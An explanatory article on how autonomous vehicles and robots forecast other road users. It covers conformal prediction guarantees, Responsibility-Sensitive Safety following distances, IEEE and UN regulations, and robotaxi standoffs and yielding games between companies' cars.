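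There are only n past errors to choose from, so k can't be larger than n. If (n + 1)(1 − δ) is greater than n, no past error is large enough to guarantee the coverage, and the rule gives an infinite radius. A finite radius requires

(n + 1)(1 − δ) ≤ n

which simplifies to n ≥ 1/δ − 1.

| δ | Fewest past cases for a finite radius |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 99 |
| 0.001 | 999 |
| 10^-8 | 99,999,999 |

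The δ of 10^-8 that Cheng and colleagues wanted for self-driving cars therefore requires about 100 million comparable cases. A large fleet can record that many, since 100 million ten-second periods at 20 mph amount to about 5.6 million miles, a small part of what Waymo's robotaxis have driven. But at the minimum number of cases, the radius is the largest error in the collection, so one car that spun across three lanes would set the size of the circle around every car on the road.

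A smaller region for ordinary traffic requires grouping similar situations together, and then each group needs its own 100 million cases.

### An average over situations

Like any coverage figure, the guarantee is only an average. Suppose one vehicle in 50 is a bus, as in the earlier example, and a car uses a δ of 0.1. Its regions could contain 91.8% of the other vehicles and no buses, and the overall coverage would still be 90%. The ranking of errors would not reveal the problem, because buses would make up only a fifth of the violations.

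Engineers can rank the errors of buses separately. Prashar (2024) suggests ranking errors separately by situation, such as turning, merging and driving straight along a motorway, in *Robust Conformal Prediction for Adaptive Motion Planning Among Interactive Agents*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology. For a δ of 0.001, a separate radius for buses requires a sample of about 50,000 vehicles, enough to include 999 buses. If one vehicle in a million is a pickup towed backwards, a separate radius for such vehicles at the same δ requires a sample of about a billion. The car also has to recognise these vehicles on the road.

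### Past cases that no longer resemble new ones

Exchangeability fails when conditions change after the engineers have collected the forecaster's errors. The faulty feature in Cruise's software, for example, made earlier errors a poor guide to later ones. Robust conformal prediction assumes a limit on how far the distribution of errors can move, and enlarges the radius so that the guarantee holds for every distribution within that limit. The guarantee fails if the distribution moves further than the limit, but setting the limit too high makes the regions too large to use.

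A limit on forecasting error can be tighter if the car can observe what has changed. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) trained a network to generate artificial forecasting errors for a given condition, such as a certain traffic density. To set the limit, the car measures the current condition, generates 500 to 1,000 matching errors, ranks them and adds a margin for the difference between artificial and real errors.

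The researchers tested this in a simulated two-lane corridor with two other moving vehicles, using average sideways speed as the condition. The method met its 90% target in ten changed settings, including five the network had not trained on. A planner that used a radius from one original setting often came too close to the other vehicles when it had to fix its whole path in advance. It had fewer collisions when it could keep replanning, even where its coverage was poor.

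### When the car's own move changes the data

A car can also break exchangeability through its own driving. Suppose engineers record a forecaster's errors in predicting pedestrians around a car that keeps well away from them. The errors are small, so the engineers give the car a small radius, and it begins to pass closer. Pedestrians now step back, stop or hurry, and the recorded errors no longer reflect how well the forecaster predicts them. If the engineers record new errors and calculate a new radius, the car changes its path again, and the pedestrians react to that change too. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a chicken-and-egg problem.

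The error can go in either direction, as Binny and Dixit found in simulations with two and three vehicles. They collected prediction errors while the vehicles planned without a safety margin, then gave one vehicle a margin based on those errors. With two vehicles, the margin was too large. Only 0.3% of actual positions fell outside the predicted regions, against an allowance of 15%, and the vehicles sometimes blocked each other and got stuck. When three vehicles all used such margins, the margins were too small, and 40.4% of positions fell outside, against an allowance of 10%.

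Binny and Dixit address this by repeating the calibration. The vehicle drives with its new margin, collects new errors, and moves the margin part of the way towards the value they imply, repeating these steps until the margin settles. In tests with three vehicles, when the forecaster was also retrained each time, the share outside the regions fell to 7.1%. The vehicles reached their goals without a collision in 97% of runs, compared with 88.5% after a single calibration. Without retraining, the share was 11.0%, slightly over the limit, and the margins began to drift again if the process continued. The method also requires driving with margins that have not yet been corrected, which is acceptable in a simulator but not among pedestrians.

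Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues want every round to be safe, including the early ones. They start with a radius large enough for any plan, and assume a limit κ on how far other people's paths can shift for each metre by which the radius changes. If the old radius is r and the new errors imply a radius of q, the next radius r′ has to cover both q and the reaction to the change:

r′ = q + κ(r − r′)

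Solving for the next radius, r′, gives (q + κr) / (1 + κ). In a simulation with drones, r was 8 metres, q was 1.31 metres and κ was 0.6, so the next radius was 3.82 metres. Ordinary recalibration would have set it to 1.31 metres immediately. After several more rounds, the radius settled at about 1 metre.

Another simulation had a car and a pedestrian who moves away from it, with a forecaster that leaves out this reaction. The ordinary conformal method gave a radius of about 0.54, and its coverage was close to zero, although the target was 90%. The robust method kept its coverage at the target with a radius of about 0.78, which is 44% wider, but the car's plan scored worse on its planning objective. The ordinary method's failure did not put the pedestrian in more danger, because the pedestrian left the region by backing away from the car. But the method would fail in the same way if people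 reacted by stepping toward the car.

The formula's weak point is its assumption that κ is below 1, because nobody has shown that people's reactions stay within that limit. A pedestrian at a kerb may wait if the car is doing 20 mph but cross if it slows to 18, so a slight change in the car's plan can move the pedestrian by several metres.

### The cost of assuming the worst

Prashar's planner widens its regions only when it seems necessary. It compares each vehicle's recent movements with the forecasts it made a moment earlier. If the error is unusually large, the planner treats the vehicle as reacting to the car and estimates how much its errors have grown. It can't observe future errors, so it multiplies past ones by

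1 / (1 − 0.2 exp(−d² / 128))

where d is the distance to the vehicle in metres. The factor is 1.14 at 8 metres and approaches 1.25 as the distance shrinks to zero.

Prashar tested the planner in BITS, a traffic simulator whose vehicles are trained on traffic recordings from Boston and Singapore. To create unfamiliar behaviour, Prashar varied the vehicles' speeds by up to 20% and added more vehicles around the planner's car every four seconds. The target coverage was 80%.

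| Planner | Coverage | Average region size | Average closest distance | Time in a collision or off the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No allowance for reactions | 70% | 0.50 m | 0.27 m | 22% |
| Wider regions after a surprise | 77% | 0.52 m | 0.39 m | 16% |
| Worst case at all times | 93% | 0.73 m | 0.43 m | 24% |

The planner that always assumed the worst had by far the best coverage but also the most failures. When there were vehicles on both sides, its regions left no free path, and it often drove off the road. The adaptive planner failed least often, and its regions were only slightly larger than those of the planner that made no allowance.

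It still fell short of 80%, which is not surprising, because Prashar chose a formula for how errors grow instead of measuring their growth. Because of the artificial changes in speed, the test also does not isolate reactions to the car. The failure rates are far too high for any real vehicle and are useful only for comparing the three planners.

### A robot arm that predicts a worker's movements

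Conformal prediction has come closer to a practical safety standard in factories, where a robot arm can simply stop. Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, built a system that uses cameras to locate 13 joints of a worker's body. A network uses the last two seconds of movement to predict where each joint will be over the next 0.4 seconds and how uncertain each prediction is. Conformal prediction turns each uncertainty into the radius of a sphere, with a target coverage of 99.99%. Before each small movement, the robot checks whether it could make the movement and then stop completely without touching any area the worker might reach. If it can't, it follows the last plan that passed, which ends in a stop.

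A separate monitor looks for camera images and movements unlike those in the training data. When it finds one, the system briefly uses its earlier predictions instead of the new ones. This avoids many interruptions, but Thumm and colleagues acknowledge that the coverage guarantee doesn't apply to reused predictions.

On recordings of a person new to the system, 0.016% of joint positions fell outside their spheres, slightly more than the target allowed. Without the conformal step, the same network's Gaussian regions missed 0.68% of positions, about 40 times as many. The usual alternative, based on an international standard, assumes that any part of the body can move at 2 metres per second in any direction. The conformal regions had a median volume 7.6 times smaller than the regions this method produces, so the robot could keep working much closer to the person.

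The coverage applies to one joint at one moment. A full prediction contains 130 such positions, and 1.3% of full predictions had at least one position outside its sphere. The robot checks its plan 250 times a second, so if 1.3% of those checks used such a prediction, that would be about 11,700 an hour.

Almost none of these faulty predictions would cause harm, because the robot is rarely where the prediction is wrong. To estimate how rarely, Thumm and colleagues placed the faulty predictions at random positions around a simulated robot 265 billion times. Four placements led to a contact that the robot's check had missed. They calculated from this, with 99.999% confidence, that dangerous failures occur at most 9.5 × 10^-7 times per hour, just under the limit of 10^-6 that robots working beside people commonly have to meet. They note that certification would also require backup hardware, which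 their system lacks. The robot always stopped before the operator could reach it in their trials with a real arm.

The failure rate depends on the test conditions. Thumm and colleagues set the radii using half the recordings of one person and tested them on recordings of another, so the results show little about how coverage varies between workers. They also removed movements faster than 2 metres per second, because the standard assumes there are none, although a sudden lunge is one of the movements most likely to make a forecast fail. The simulated person was in the robot's path for only 2.3 minutes per hour, at positions chosen without regard to what the robot was doing. A worker reaching for a part held by the robot will be near it much more often, and will move differently because the robot is there.

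## Fixed assumptions about other vehicles instead of probabilities

Engineers can design a car to keep a safe distance by setting limits on what other vehicles might reasonably do, such as how hard they can brake, and making sure the car copes with anything within those limits. The car then doesn't need to estimate how likely each action is. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, proposed a set of such rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).

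### The argument against proving safety by mileage

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours of driving. They expect society to accept self-driving cars only if their rate is 1,000 times lower, or one per billion hours. At 30 mph, a billion hours is 30 billion miles, about 110 times as far as Waymo's robotaxis had driven without a human driver by June 2026.

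Even that distance would prove little. If a car has a fatal accident with probability p in each hour, its chance of driving 1/p hours without one is

(1 − p)^(1/p)

If an event has probability p in each independent trial, the chance that it never occurs in 1/p trials is at least e^−2, or about 14%, for any p below 0.1. When p is very small, the chance is about 37%. A car that averages one fatal accident per billion hours would therefore have more than a one-in-three chance of driving a billion hours without one. To reduce that chance to 5%, it would have to drive about 3 billion hours, or 90 billion miles at 30 miles per hour. Any change to the planning software could introduce a new failure, so the mileage count would have to restart after each change.

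In their view, simulated miles don't solve the problem. Suppose a simulator reproduces the accident rate of one software version almost perfectly. A new version might occasionally do something odd that confuses human drivers and causes an accident. The simulator may not include that reaction, because the old version never provoked it.

The argument is strongest for deaths and for this very strict target, which the researchers took partly from aviation. Injuries are more common, so a few hundred million miles were enough to compare Waymo's cars with human drivers. By the same arithmetic, a car would have to drive about 90 million miles without a fatal accident to show with 95% confidence that it has them no more often than human drivers do.

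### Deriving the following distance

Under RSS, a car should never cause an accident and should be able to compensate for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. RSS does not promise that the car will never be in an accident, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can't stop the one beside it from steering into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues based these aims on the duty of care in tort law, which obliges people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others.

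They turned it into five rules. A car must not hit another from behind or cut in recklessly. It must treat right of way as something others give, and be careful where visibility is limited. It must avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another.

The first rule leads to a formula for the following distance. Two cars are driving in the same direction in one lane, and the symbols are:

- v, the speed of the rear car, and v_f, the speed of the front car
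- ρ, the rear car's response time
- a, the most that the rear car might accelerate during that time
- b_min, the least deceleration that the rear car will then apply
- b_max, the greatest deceleration that the front car might apply

In the worst case, the front car brakes at b_max just as the rear car starts to accelerate. The front car stops after v_f²/(2b_max). The rear car travels vρ + aρ²/2 during its response time and reaches a speed of v + ρa, from which it needs another (v + ρa)²/(2b_min) to stop. The gap has to cover the difference between the two stopping distances:

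d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + ρa)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)

If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. Comparing only the stopping points is enough as long as b_min is smaller than b_max, because once the two cars reach the same speed, the front car is slower from then on and the gap keeps shrinking until both have stopped.

If both cars travel at 20 metres per second (45 mph), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 3, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 metres per second squared, the distance is 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25, about 43 metres. Changing only the assumption about the front car's brakes gives the following results. The last column assumes that every car is 5 metres long and keeps exactly the calculated distance.

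| Hardest braking by the front car (m/s²) | Safe distance | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 35 m | 1,810 |
| 8 | 43 m | 1,500 |
| 10 | 48 m | 1,350 |
| No limit | 68 m | 980 |

The right distance therefore depends on how the front car is built, which the rear car can't measure. If the rear car leaves 43 metres and the front car brakes at 10 metres per second squared, the rear car could hit it at about 14 mph. This would happen only in the full worst case. If the rear car held its speed during the half second instead of accelerating, it would stop 3 metres short of the front car.

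RSS also specifies what the rear car must do when the gap becomes too small, for example because the front car slows. The rear car may accelerate at no more than *a* during the response time, and must then brake at *b_min* or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Every such episode begins at a safe distance, so by the formula it ends without a collision, and the next one also begins at a safe distance, which extends the argument to the whole drive. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) checked the proof with a theorem prover, a program that verifies each logical step, and generated Python code from the verified model.

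When several vehicles are nearby, the car calculates a limit on its own acceleration for each one and follows the strictest. Twenty vehicles therefore require only twenty calculations, whereas predicting their joint behaviour could require considering the million combinations of intentions that make inference hard.

### Wrong forecasts and wrong measurements

The Cruise car in San Francisco braked too late because it predicted that the rear of the bus would keep moving. The RSS distance depends on the bus's current speed and how hard it could brake, so the car would have had to slow down regardless of its prediction for the hidden front section. In Mountain View, Google's car pulled out because it predicted that the bus would yield. The rule against reckless cutting in would have required the car to leave the bus enough room to stop.

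RSS would have been less help to the pedestrian in Tempe. Uber's software kept discarding her earlier positions and often treated her as stationary, so RSS would often have received the wrong speed for her and calculated the wrong safe distance.

The sensors therefore still need statistical evidence, but much less of it. If two sensor systems each fail about once in 30,000 hours, independently of each other, both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use this kind of reasoning to argue that roughly 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough to validate the sensing. Cheng and colleagues accepted the same reasoning for sensors but rejected it for predictions of human behaviour, which RSS replaces with fixed assumptions.

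### A standard list of assumptions

The RSS formula needs numbers for other people's behaviour, and each company could choose its own. In 2022 IEEE, a professional body for engineers, issued the standard IEEE 2846 to give companies a common starting point. It defines a minimum set of assumptions about the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users that developers have to consider in their safety models. The standard doesn't require RSS or any other particular model.

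IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) illustrates the choice between having a car allow for someone to "jump laterally into the road" at any moment and having it allow only for what experience makes foreseeable. A car that did the first could hardly pass a busy pavement. But it is easy to exclude too much, as Uber did when its software made no allowance for jaywalkers.

Besides listing the assumptions, someone has to choose their values. A companion document, IEEE 3321, covers how to choose values for a given situation, update them as the situation develops, and validate the choice (IEEE, 2024). IEEE also approved an amendment to the original standard in 2025.

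### The careful driver in UN Regulation 157

Regulators use fixed assumptions too. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which can take over driving on a motorway, and it first limited them to 60 km/h. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), an entry on a website that tracks vehicle rules, describes an amendment that raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes.

The regulation sets a minimum following distance for each speed. In the text on Lexploria, a legal database, the time gap rises from 1 second at 7.2 km/h to 1.6 seconds at 60 km/h, or a distance of 26.7 metres. With the values in the worked example, RSS would require 32.6 metres at that speed. If the rear car could be relied on to brake at 5 metres per second squared instead of 4, RSS would require 24.3 metres. The regulation's figure lies between the two, but its table doesn't show the underlying assumptions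 about either car's brakes.

For situations without a specific requirement, the system must do at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver" could in minimising the risk. To make this testable, the regulation provides two computer models of such a driver. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) explains how to use a model of this kind:

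1. Use recorded traffic to decide which situations are reasonably foreseeable, such as how closely another car might cut in.
2. Simulate the driver model across that range and note which collisions it avoids.
3. Put the automated system through the same range and check that it does better than the driver model.

A collision counts as unpreventable if the driver model can't avoid it, so the result depends on how quickly the model reacts and how hard it brakes. It also depends on how the simulation describes each event. In *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, De Gelder and Op den Camp (2024) compared recorded events with a simulator's simplified versions and found that the choice of simplification significantly changed the outcomes. They criticise the regulation for adopting one set of simplifications without examining it.

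The vehicle's build also matters. When regulators extended the rules to buses and trucks in 2021, they applied a minimum braking performance of 5 metres per second squared to heavy vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *World Forum for the Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations*.

### The UN rules adopted in 2026

In June 2026 a UN forum of governments approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* describes two votes on identical rules, one under a 1958 agreement whose members accept each other's vehicle approvals, and one under a 1998 agreement that covers the United States, China and Canada and has no mutual recognition.

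As of early December 2026, the version under the 1958 agreement, Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the members on 30 July, and the regulation will take effect after six months unless more than a fifth of the 62 members (at least 13) object. The version under the 1998 agreement, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, does not change any country's law by itself. According to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, the United States almost certainly won't copy it into its own regulations.

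According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, the central requirement is that an automated driving system (ADS) must be free from unreasonable safety risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. Sidley quotes other provisions from the January draft, including that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". Manufacturers must show that their systems meet these requirements with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. They must also run an audited safety management system and monitor their vehicles on the road.

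The published accounts of these rules do not indicate that predictions have to be calibrated. Sidley found no quantitative performance requirements in the draft, which would mean it sets no required coverage or maximum calibration error. The numbers in Regulation 157 concern following distances and avoided collisions. The European Union's own regulation for fully automated vehicles uses an accident rate per hour as its validation target. A car with badly calibrated forecasts can meet any of these standards if it leaves enough room or brakes well enough.

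A manufacturer could still include calibration in its safety case, and an assessor would have good reason to ask for it if the case relied on predicted probabilities. But the rules don't prescribe a method. Proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* uses the careful driver as a general comparator, calls for manufacturers to explain how they apply it, and doesn't treat any one approach as better.

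In October the European Commission presented tests of safety indicators on recordings that included 1,402 crashes, as listed by GlobalAutoRegs. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883, which means it would rank a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen normal drive about 88% of the time. The score depends only on the ranking, so it would stay the same if every stated risk were ten times too low.

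Japan raised another difficulty at the same meeting. Some newer systems use a single AI model for the whole driving task, from camera images to decisions. Such a model may never output a probability that another car will cut in, so an assessor would have no forecast to compare with what happened.

### The probability behind a reasonable limit

Setting b_max at 8 metres per second squared treats harder braking as if it had zero probability. This simplification can be sensible, but only if harder braking is rare enough, and the word "reasonable" does not specify how rare that is. In the terms of the traffic tests, the chance that the front car exceeds the limit is a violation probability, δ, which nobody has specified.

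The limit also implies a judgement about how bad a delay is compared with a crash. Suppose the delay from keeping an extra 5 metres for a whole trip counts as a loss of 0.01, on a scale where a crash counts as 50. Then leaving 43 metres instead of 48 is right only if the extra distance would prevent a crash on fewer than 1 in 5,000 trips. A regulator who picks 43 metres has accepted some such figure, even if nobody calculated it.

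RSS therefore still faces part of the statistical problem. Its proof shows that the car won't hit the one in front if the assumptions hold. To conclude that such crashes happen less than once in a billion hours, engineers also need to know how often the assumptions fail. Those failures are rare behaviour, which the learned models estimated badly.

A limit on braking is easier to defend than a limit on response time. Tyres and brakes restrict how hard a car can slow down, so a high enough b_max covers nearly every vehicle. Response time has no such physical limit, and a driver looking at a phone may take several seconds to react. When a self-driving car merges in front of someone, the gap it leaves must allow for that person's response time, and at 20 metres per second each additional second adds more than 20 metres to the gap. Any usable limit on response time will therefore exclude some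 real drivers.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off. They point out that the rear car can't know the front car's true braking limit, and that the proof fails if the front car brakes harder than assumed. They argue that regulators should set the assumed values, because human drivers already rely on similar assumptions without stating them. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) likewise treats the line between assertive and aggressive driving as dependent on what a particular society accepts.

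This reply is convincing about accountability, because anyone can read a limit of 8 metres per second squared and argue for 10, while a probability inside a neural network is much harder to read or dispute. A fixed limit also has a statistical advantage, because evidence about how hard other people's cars brake remains useful after a company updates its own software, and companies could pool it. A record of crash-free miles applies only to one version of one system. But publishing the limit doesn't show how often traffic exceeds it. The monitoring that the new UN rules require could help to measure this if manufacturers recorded such cases.

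### When safe limits obstruct traffic

Higher limits make the assumptions fail less often, but they also slow everyone down. With no limit on the front car's braking, the car has to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were stationary, and a lane carries about a third fewer cars than with a limit of 8. Even 43 metres leaves room for another driver to move in. The gap is then too small, so the car has to drop back, which opens a new gap for the next driver. In a dense crowd, this kind of caution leads to the freezing robot problem.

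Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues designed RSS to let a car move into a gap if the driver behind can respond safely. They argue that a car that changed lanes only when nobody else had to adjust would block traffic. They also suggest different parameter values for wet or icy roads, and for automated cars that react faster or brake better than people.

The new UN rules also address obstruction. The draft included a provision on unreasonable disruption to traffic. A British proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) makes clear that the provision still permits normal interaction, such as joining traffic from a ramp, even when other drivers have to change speed. "Unreasonable" again has no numerical threshold.

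A fixed threshold can also make the ride abrupt, because the formula doesn't require the car to brake until the gap becomes unsafe, and then the car must brake firmly. *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (2023) describes an alternative, the Fuzzy Safety Model, which imitates defensive human drivers. It slows the car early and comfortably in anticipation of an emergency, so the car needs to brake harshly less often.

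### Learned forecasts above a fixed minimum

Engineers can use both forecasts and fixed rules. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues themselves use machine learning to judge which manoeuvre will work out best, and RSS to exclude the unsafe ones.

One way to build such a car is to put a simple checker between the planner and the controls. The planner can be a neural network that nobody fully understands. The checker calculates the RSS limits and overrides any command that would break them. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic behind the model, cites several designs of this kind, including Simplex, in which a simple, trusted controller takes over from a more capable but less trusted one when necessary, and a version of RSS that allows for uncertainty in what the sensors detect.

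The effect depends on whether the forecast can weaken the rule. Suppose the forecast may only increase the distance. If the planner predicts with high confidence that the car ahead will keep its speed and proposes a gap of 25 metres, the checker enforces the minimum of 43. If the planner predicts sudden braking and proposes 60 metres, the checker allows it. An overconfident forecast therefore cannot reduce the gap below the minimum, although a forecast that exaggerates danger can still slow traffic.

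Suppose the car also uses its forecast to set the values in the formula, as a system that updates its assumptions during a drive might do. It classifies the vehicle ahead as a heavy truck that can't brake harder than 6 metres per second squared, and shortens the gap to 35 metres. This is useful when the forecast is right. But if one in ten of the vehicles classified this way can brake at 8, the car follows those vehicles 8 metres too closely, and the proof no longer covers them. The probability of such a mistake has to be low and well measured, so a car that shortens its gaps this way depends on calibration again.

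## When robotaxis from different companies meet

In October 2026 a video from Austin, Texas, showed robotaxis from Waymo, Zoox and Tesla blocking one another on a narrow street. Each car had to predict what another company's software would do, and predictions based on human drivers may be inaccurate for this. Fixed limits on how hard a vehicle can brake apply whichever software controls it, but they don't determine which of two stationary cars should go first.

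### What the videos from Austin show

According to 快科技's *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), a Chinese news report, the street had parked cars on both sides. The video shows a Waymo and a Zoox meeting head-on, with a Tesla Cybercab also stuck. The person who filmed it said that the Waymo kept edging forward while the Cybercab reversed to make room, and that the Cybercab's repeated moves back and forth didn't help.

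快科技 attributes the standoff to driving systems that cannot negotiate with each other. *First Robotaxi Triell* (Herger, 2026), a blog post that appears to describe the same video, suggests that the cars learned to deal with human drivers and now face robotaxis that behave differently. Both explanations are inferences, and neither account includes a company statement or explains how the standoff began or ended. The cars may have been waiting for remote staff, or traffic behind them may have left no room to back up, and in either case perfect predictions of each other's behavior would not have cleared the street.

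Passengers also described two other encounters in Austin. In February, an influencer posted a video of a Tesla robotaxi swerving away from a Waymo that seemed to cross the yellow lines. Shaikh (2026) reported in *Tesla Driverless Robotaxi Avoids Collision With Waymo* that the influencer said the Waymo had pulled out "at a steeper angle than expected". The video can't show whether the Tesla's software predicted the Waymo's path correctly or predicted the wrong path and reacted in time.

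In November, a Cybercab passenger posted photos of the car stuck between two Waymos, one nose to nose with it and the other right behind it. The passenger said the Waymo in front had turned right into the wrong lane (Alvarez, 2026, *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin*). If so, the standoff began with a driving error, not necessarily a bad prediction.

None of this shows how often such encounters go wrong. 快科技 puts Waymo's Austin fleet at about 250 cars, and Alvarez reports that Tesla had registered more than 1,000 robotaxis in Texas by late October. Cars from the two fleets probably pass each other many times a day, and people rarely post videos of uneventful encounters. Crash statistics don't show the rate either. Zhou (2025), in *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness*, noted that US federal data listed more than 1,400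 Waymo crashes up to November 2025 but did not separate crashes with human drivers from those with other automated cars.

### A street blocked by one company's cars

Robotaxis running the same company's software can also block each other. On 6 December 2025, three Waymo cars blocked a dead-end street in San Francisco. Waymo told Zhou that two empty cars had made "minor contact at a low speed" during a multi-point turn. KGO's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025) reports that the third car, coming from the other direction, appeared to have stopped when it sensed them. Waymo staff had to drive the cars away.

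The video shows only the aftermath, not why the two cars touched. The long wait may have had little to do with prediction. InsideEVs' *Causing “Waymo” Problems Than Necessary!* explains that after unexpected contact, a Waymo makes a controlled stop while remote staff review its sensor data. The staff can suggest a route but can't steer the car.

Zhou lists two earlier blockages by Waymo cars in San Francisco, one involving six cars at a motorway entrance. Cruise had similar trouble in Austin, where several of its robotaxis ended up facing each other on one street. InsideEVs' *Cruise Robotaxi Fleet Causes Gridlock On Austin Street* reported that Cruise blamed heavy traffic, although footage showed few people around the cars.

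Cars that run identical software can also all make the same decision. In November 2026, a van apparently stopped in a traffic lane in San Francisco, and 23 Waymos queued behind it. *Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos* (Herger, 2026) attributes the queue to a double solid line that the cars would not cross. One of 23 human drivers would probably have crossed the line, and others might have followed.

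### Why forecasts based on human drivers can fail

As with the buses in Mountain View, a single forecast for all vehicles can hide an error about a rare kind. Suppose 1% of human drivers fail to yield, and one vehicle in 200 is another company's robotaxi that never yields. About 1.5% of all vehicles then fail to yield, so a forecast of 1% for every vehicle is close to the overall frequency but far too low for those robotaxis.

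A separate forecast for each company's cars would avoid this, but it needs many recorded encounters. If the other company's cars have yielded in all 12 recorded encounters, the true probability that they don't yield could still be as high as 22%, at the usual 95% confidence. To show that it is below 2%, the threshold from the braking example, engineers would need 149 encounters in which the cars yielded every time.

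A software update can make those examples obsolete. Human drivers change their habits slowly and at different times. But a company can immediately update the software in every car in its fleet, as Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco pointed out in KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds*. If a company releases new software every six weeks and the two fleets have two relevant encounters a week, engineers collect only about 12 examples of each version.

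The uncertainty is also more epistemic than it is with human drivers, because copies of the same software will usually do the same thing in nearly the same situation. The right probability of a given action is therefore often close to 0 or 1, but the other company's engineers don't know which. A few good examples of the software's behavior, or a message from the other car, could remove much of this uncertainty.

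Ahmed Banafa, a professor at San Jose State University, told Zhou that people use eye contact and body language to settle who goes first, while automated cars follow rigid rules and may hesitate when several of them meet. Robotaxis can still signal by moving. A driver would probably take a car backing up as an offer to let others through, and a car edging forward as a sign that it is about to go. The person filming in Austin reported both movements, but the cars stayed stuck.

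### A yielding game with two cars

Even a good model of the other car may not be enough, because what that car does depends on its prediction of the first car. Suppose two cars meet at opposite ends of a stretch of road wide enough for only one. In each round of a few seconds, each car either goes or waits without knowing the other's choice. As in the braking example, the loss is 1 for waiting and 50 for a crash.

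| | Other car waits | Other car goes |
|---|---|---|
| This car waits | Each loses 1, and a new round begins | This car loses 1, the other loses nothing |
| This car goes | This car loses nothing, the other loses 1 | Each loses 50 |

Let r be the probability that the other car goes. The threshold is the same as for braking, so a car that considers only the current round should go when r is below 0.02.

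A deadlock occurs when two cars each wait for the other to go. Suppose human drivers in a deadlock go 60% of the time in each round. A robotaxi with that forecast waits, and 84% of human drivers have gone by the end of the second round. But if the other car is a robotaxi with the same forecast, it waits too, and both stay stopped because each keeps forecasting a 60% chance that the other will go.

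A collision occurs when each car goes because it predicts that the other will wait. Suppose both cars are edging into the gap, and 99% of human drivers would stop for a car that does this. Each robotaxi then sets r, the probability that the other car won't stop, at 0.01 and goes. That estimate would be accurate for a human driver, but here the true value of r is 1 because the other robotaxi makes the same prediction and also goes.

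Learning during the encounter can turn the deadlock into a collision. Suppose each car starts with a 5% probability that the other always waits, and otherwise expects it to go 60% of the time. Each round of waiting makes it more likely that the other car always waits. The estimated probability that it goes in the next round, r, falls to 0.043 after six rounds and 0.018 after seven, which is low enough for the first car to go in the eighth. If the other car uses the same model, it has seen the same evidence and goes in the same round. At walking pace, both cars could probably brake before they touched, but they would then be deadlocked again.

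Calibration alone doesn't solve the problem. Suppose each car goes at random in 2% of rounds, and each correctly estimates the other's r as 0.02. Going and waiting then have the same expected loss, so neither car can do better by changing its behaviour in a given round. Yet it takes an average of 25 rounds for either car to go, and about 1% of encounters end with both going at once. The combined expected loss per encounter is about 50, compared with 1 if both cars followed a rule for who goes first.

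More sophisticated planners have the same problem. The joint forecasts that Trautman and Krause proposed for crowds would account for the fact that one car is likely to make room for the other. But in a symmetrical encounter, either car is equally likely to go first, and the two planners may pick different outcomes. Similarly, a planner that nudges others to yield could meet a car that is trying to do the same.

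In this game, two cars that behave differently can do better than two that behave the same way. If one company's cars always wait and the other's always go, they pass each other without trouble. Differences between companies cause problems when a car needs to know which type it has met.

### How two companies' cars behaved at junctions

Automated cars from different companies drive differently. Rahmani, Calvert and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections*, studied recordings of about 2,600 encounters at junctions with a stop sign on every approach. Some involved automated cars from Waymo or Lyft, a ride-hailing company. The researchers measured the time between the first vehicle leaving the point where the two paths met and the second vehicle reaching it. When a human driver went first, the average gaps were as follows.

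| Recordings and manoeuvre | Human driver goes second | Automated car goes second |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, crossing | 4.1 s | 5.3 s |
| Waymo, merging | 4.0 s | 4.7 s |
| Lyft, crossing | 4.7 s | 7.4 s |
| Lyft, merging | 4.6 s | 7.1 s |

These differences are large enough that a forecast calibrated on one company's cars could be miscalibrated for another's. If crossing gaps are roughly Gaussian, the averages and spreads that Rahmani and colleagues report imply that about 5% of Waymo's gaps exceed 8.2 seconds, compared with about 26% of Lyft's. Part of the difference may come from location, since the Lyft recordings are from Palo Alto and the Waymo ones are from six cities, but human drivers' gaps differed by only 0.6 seconds between the two sets of recordings.

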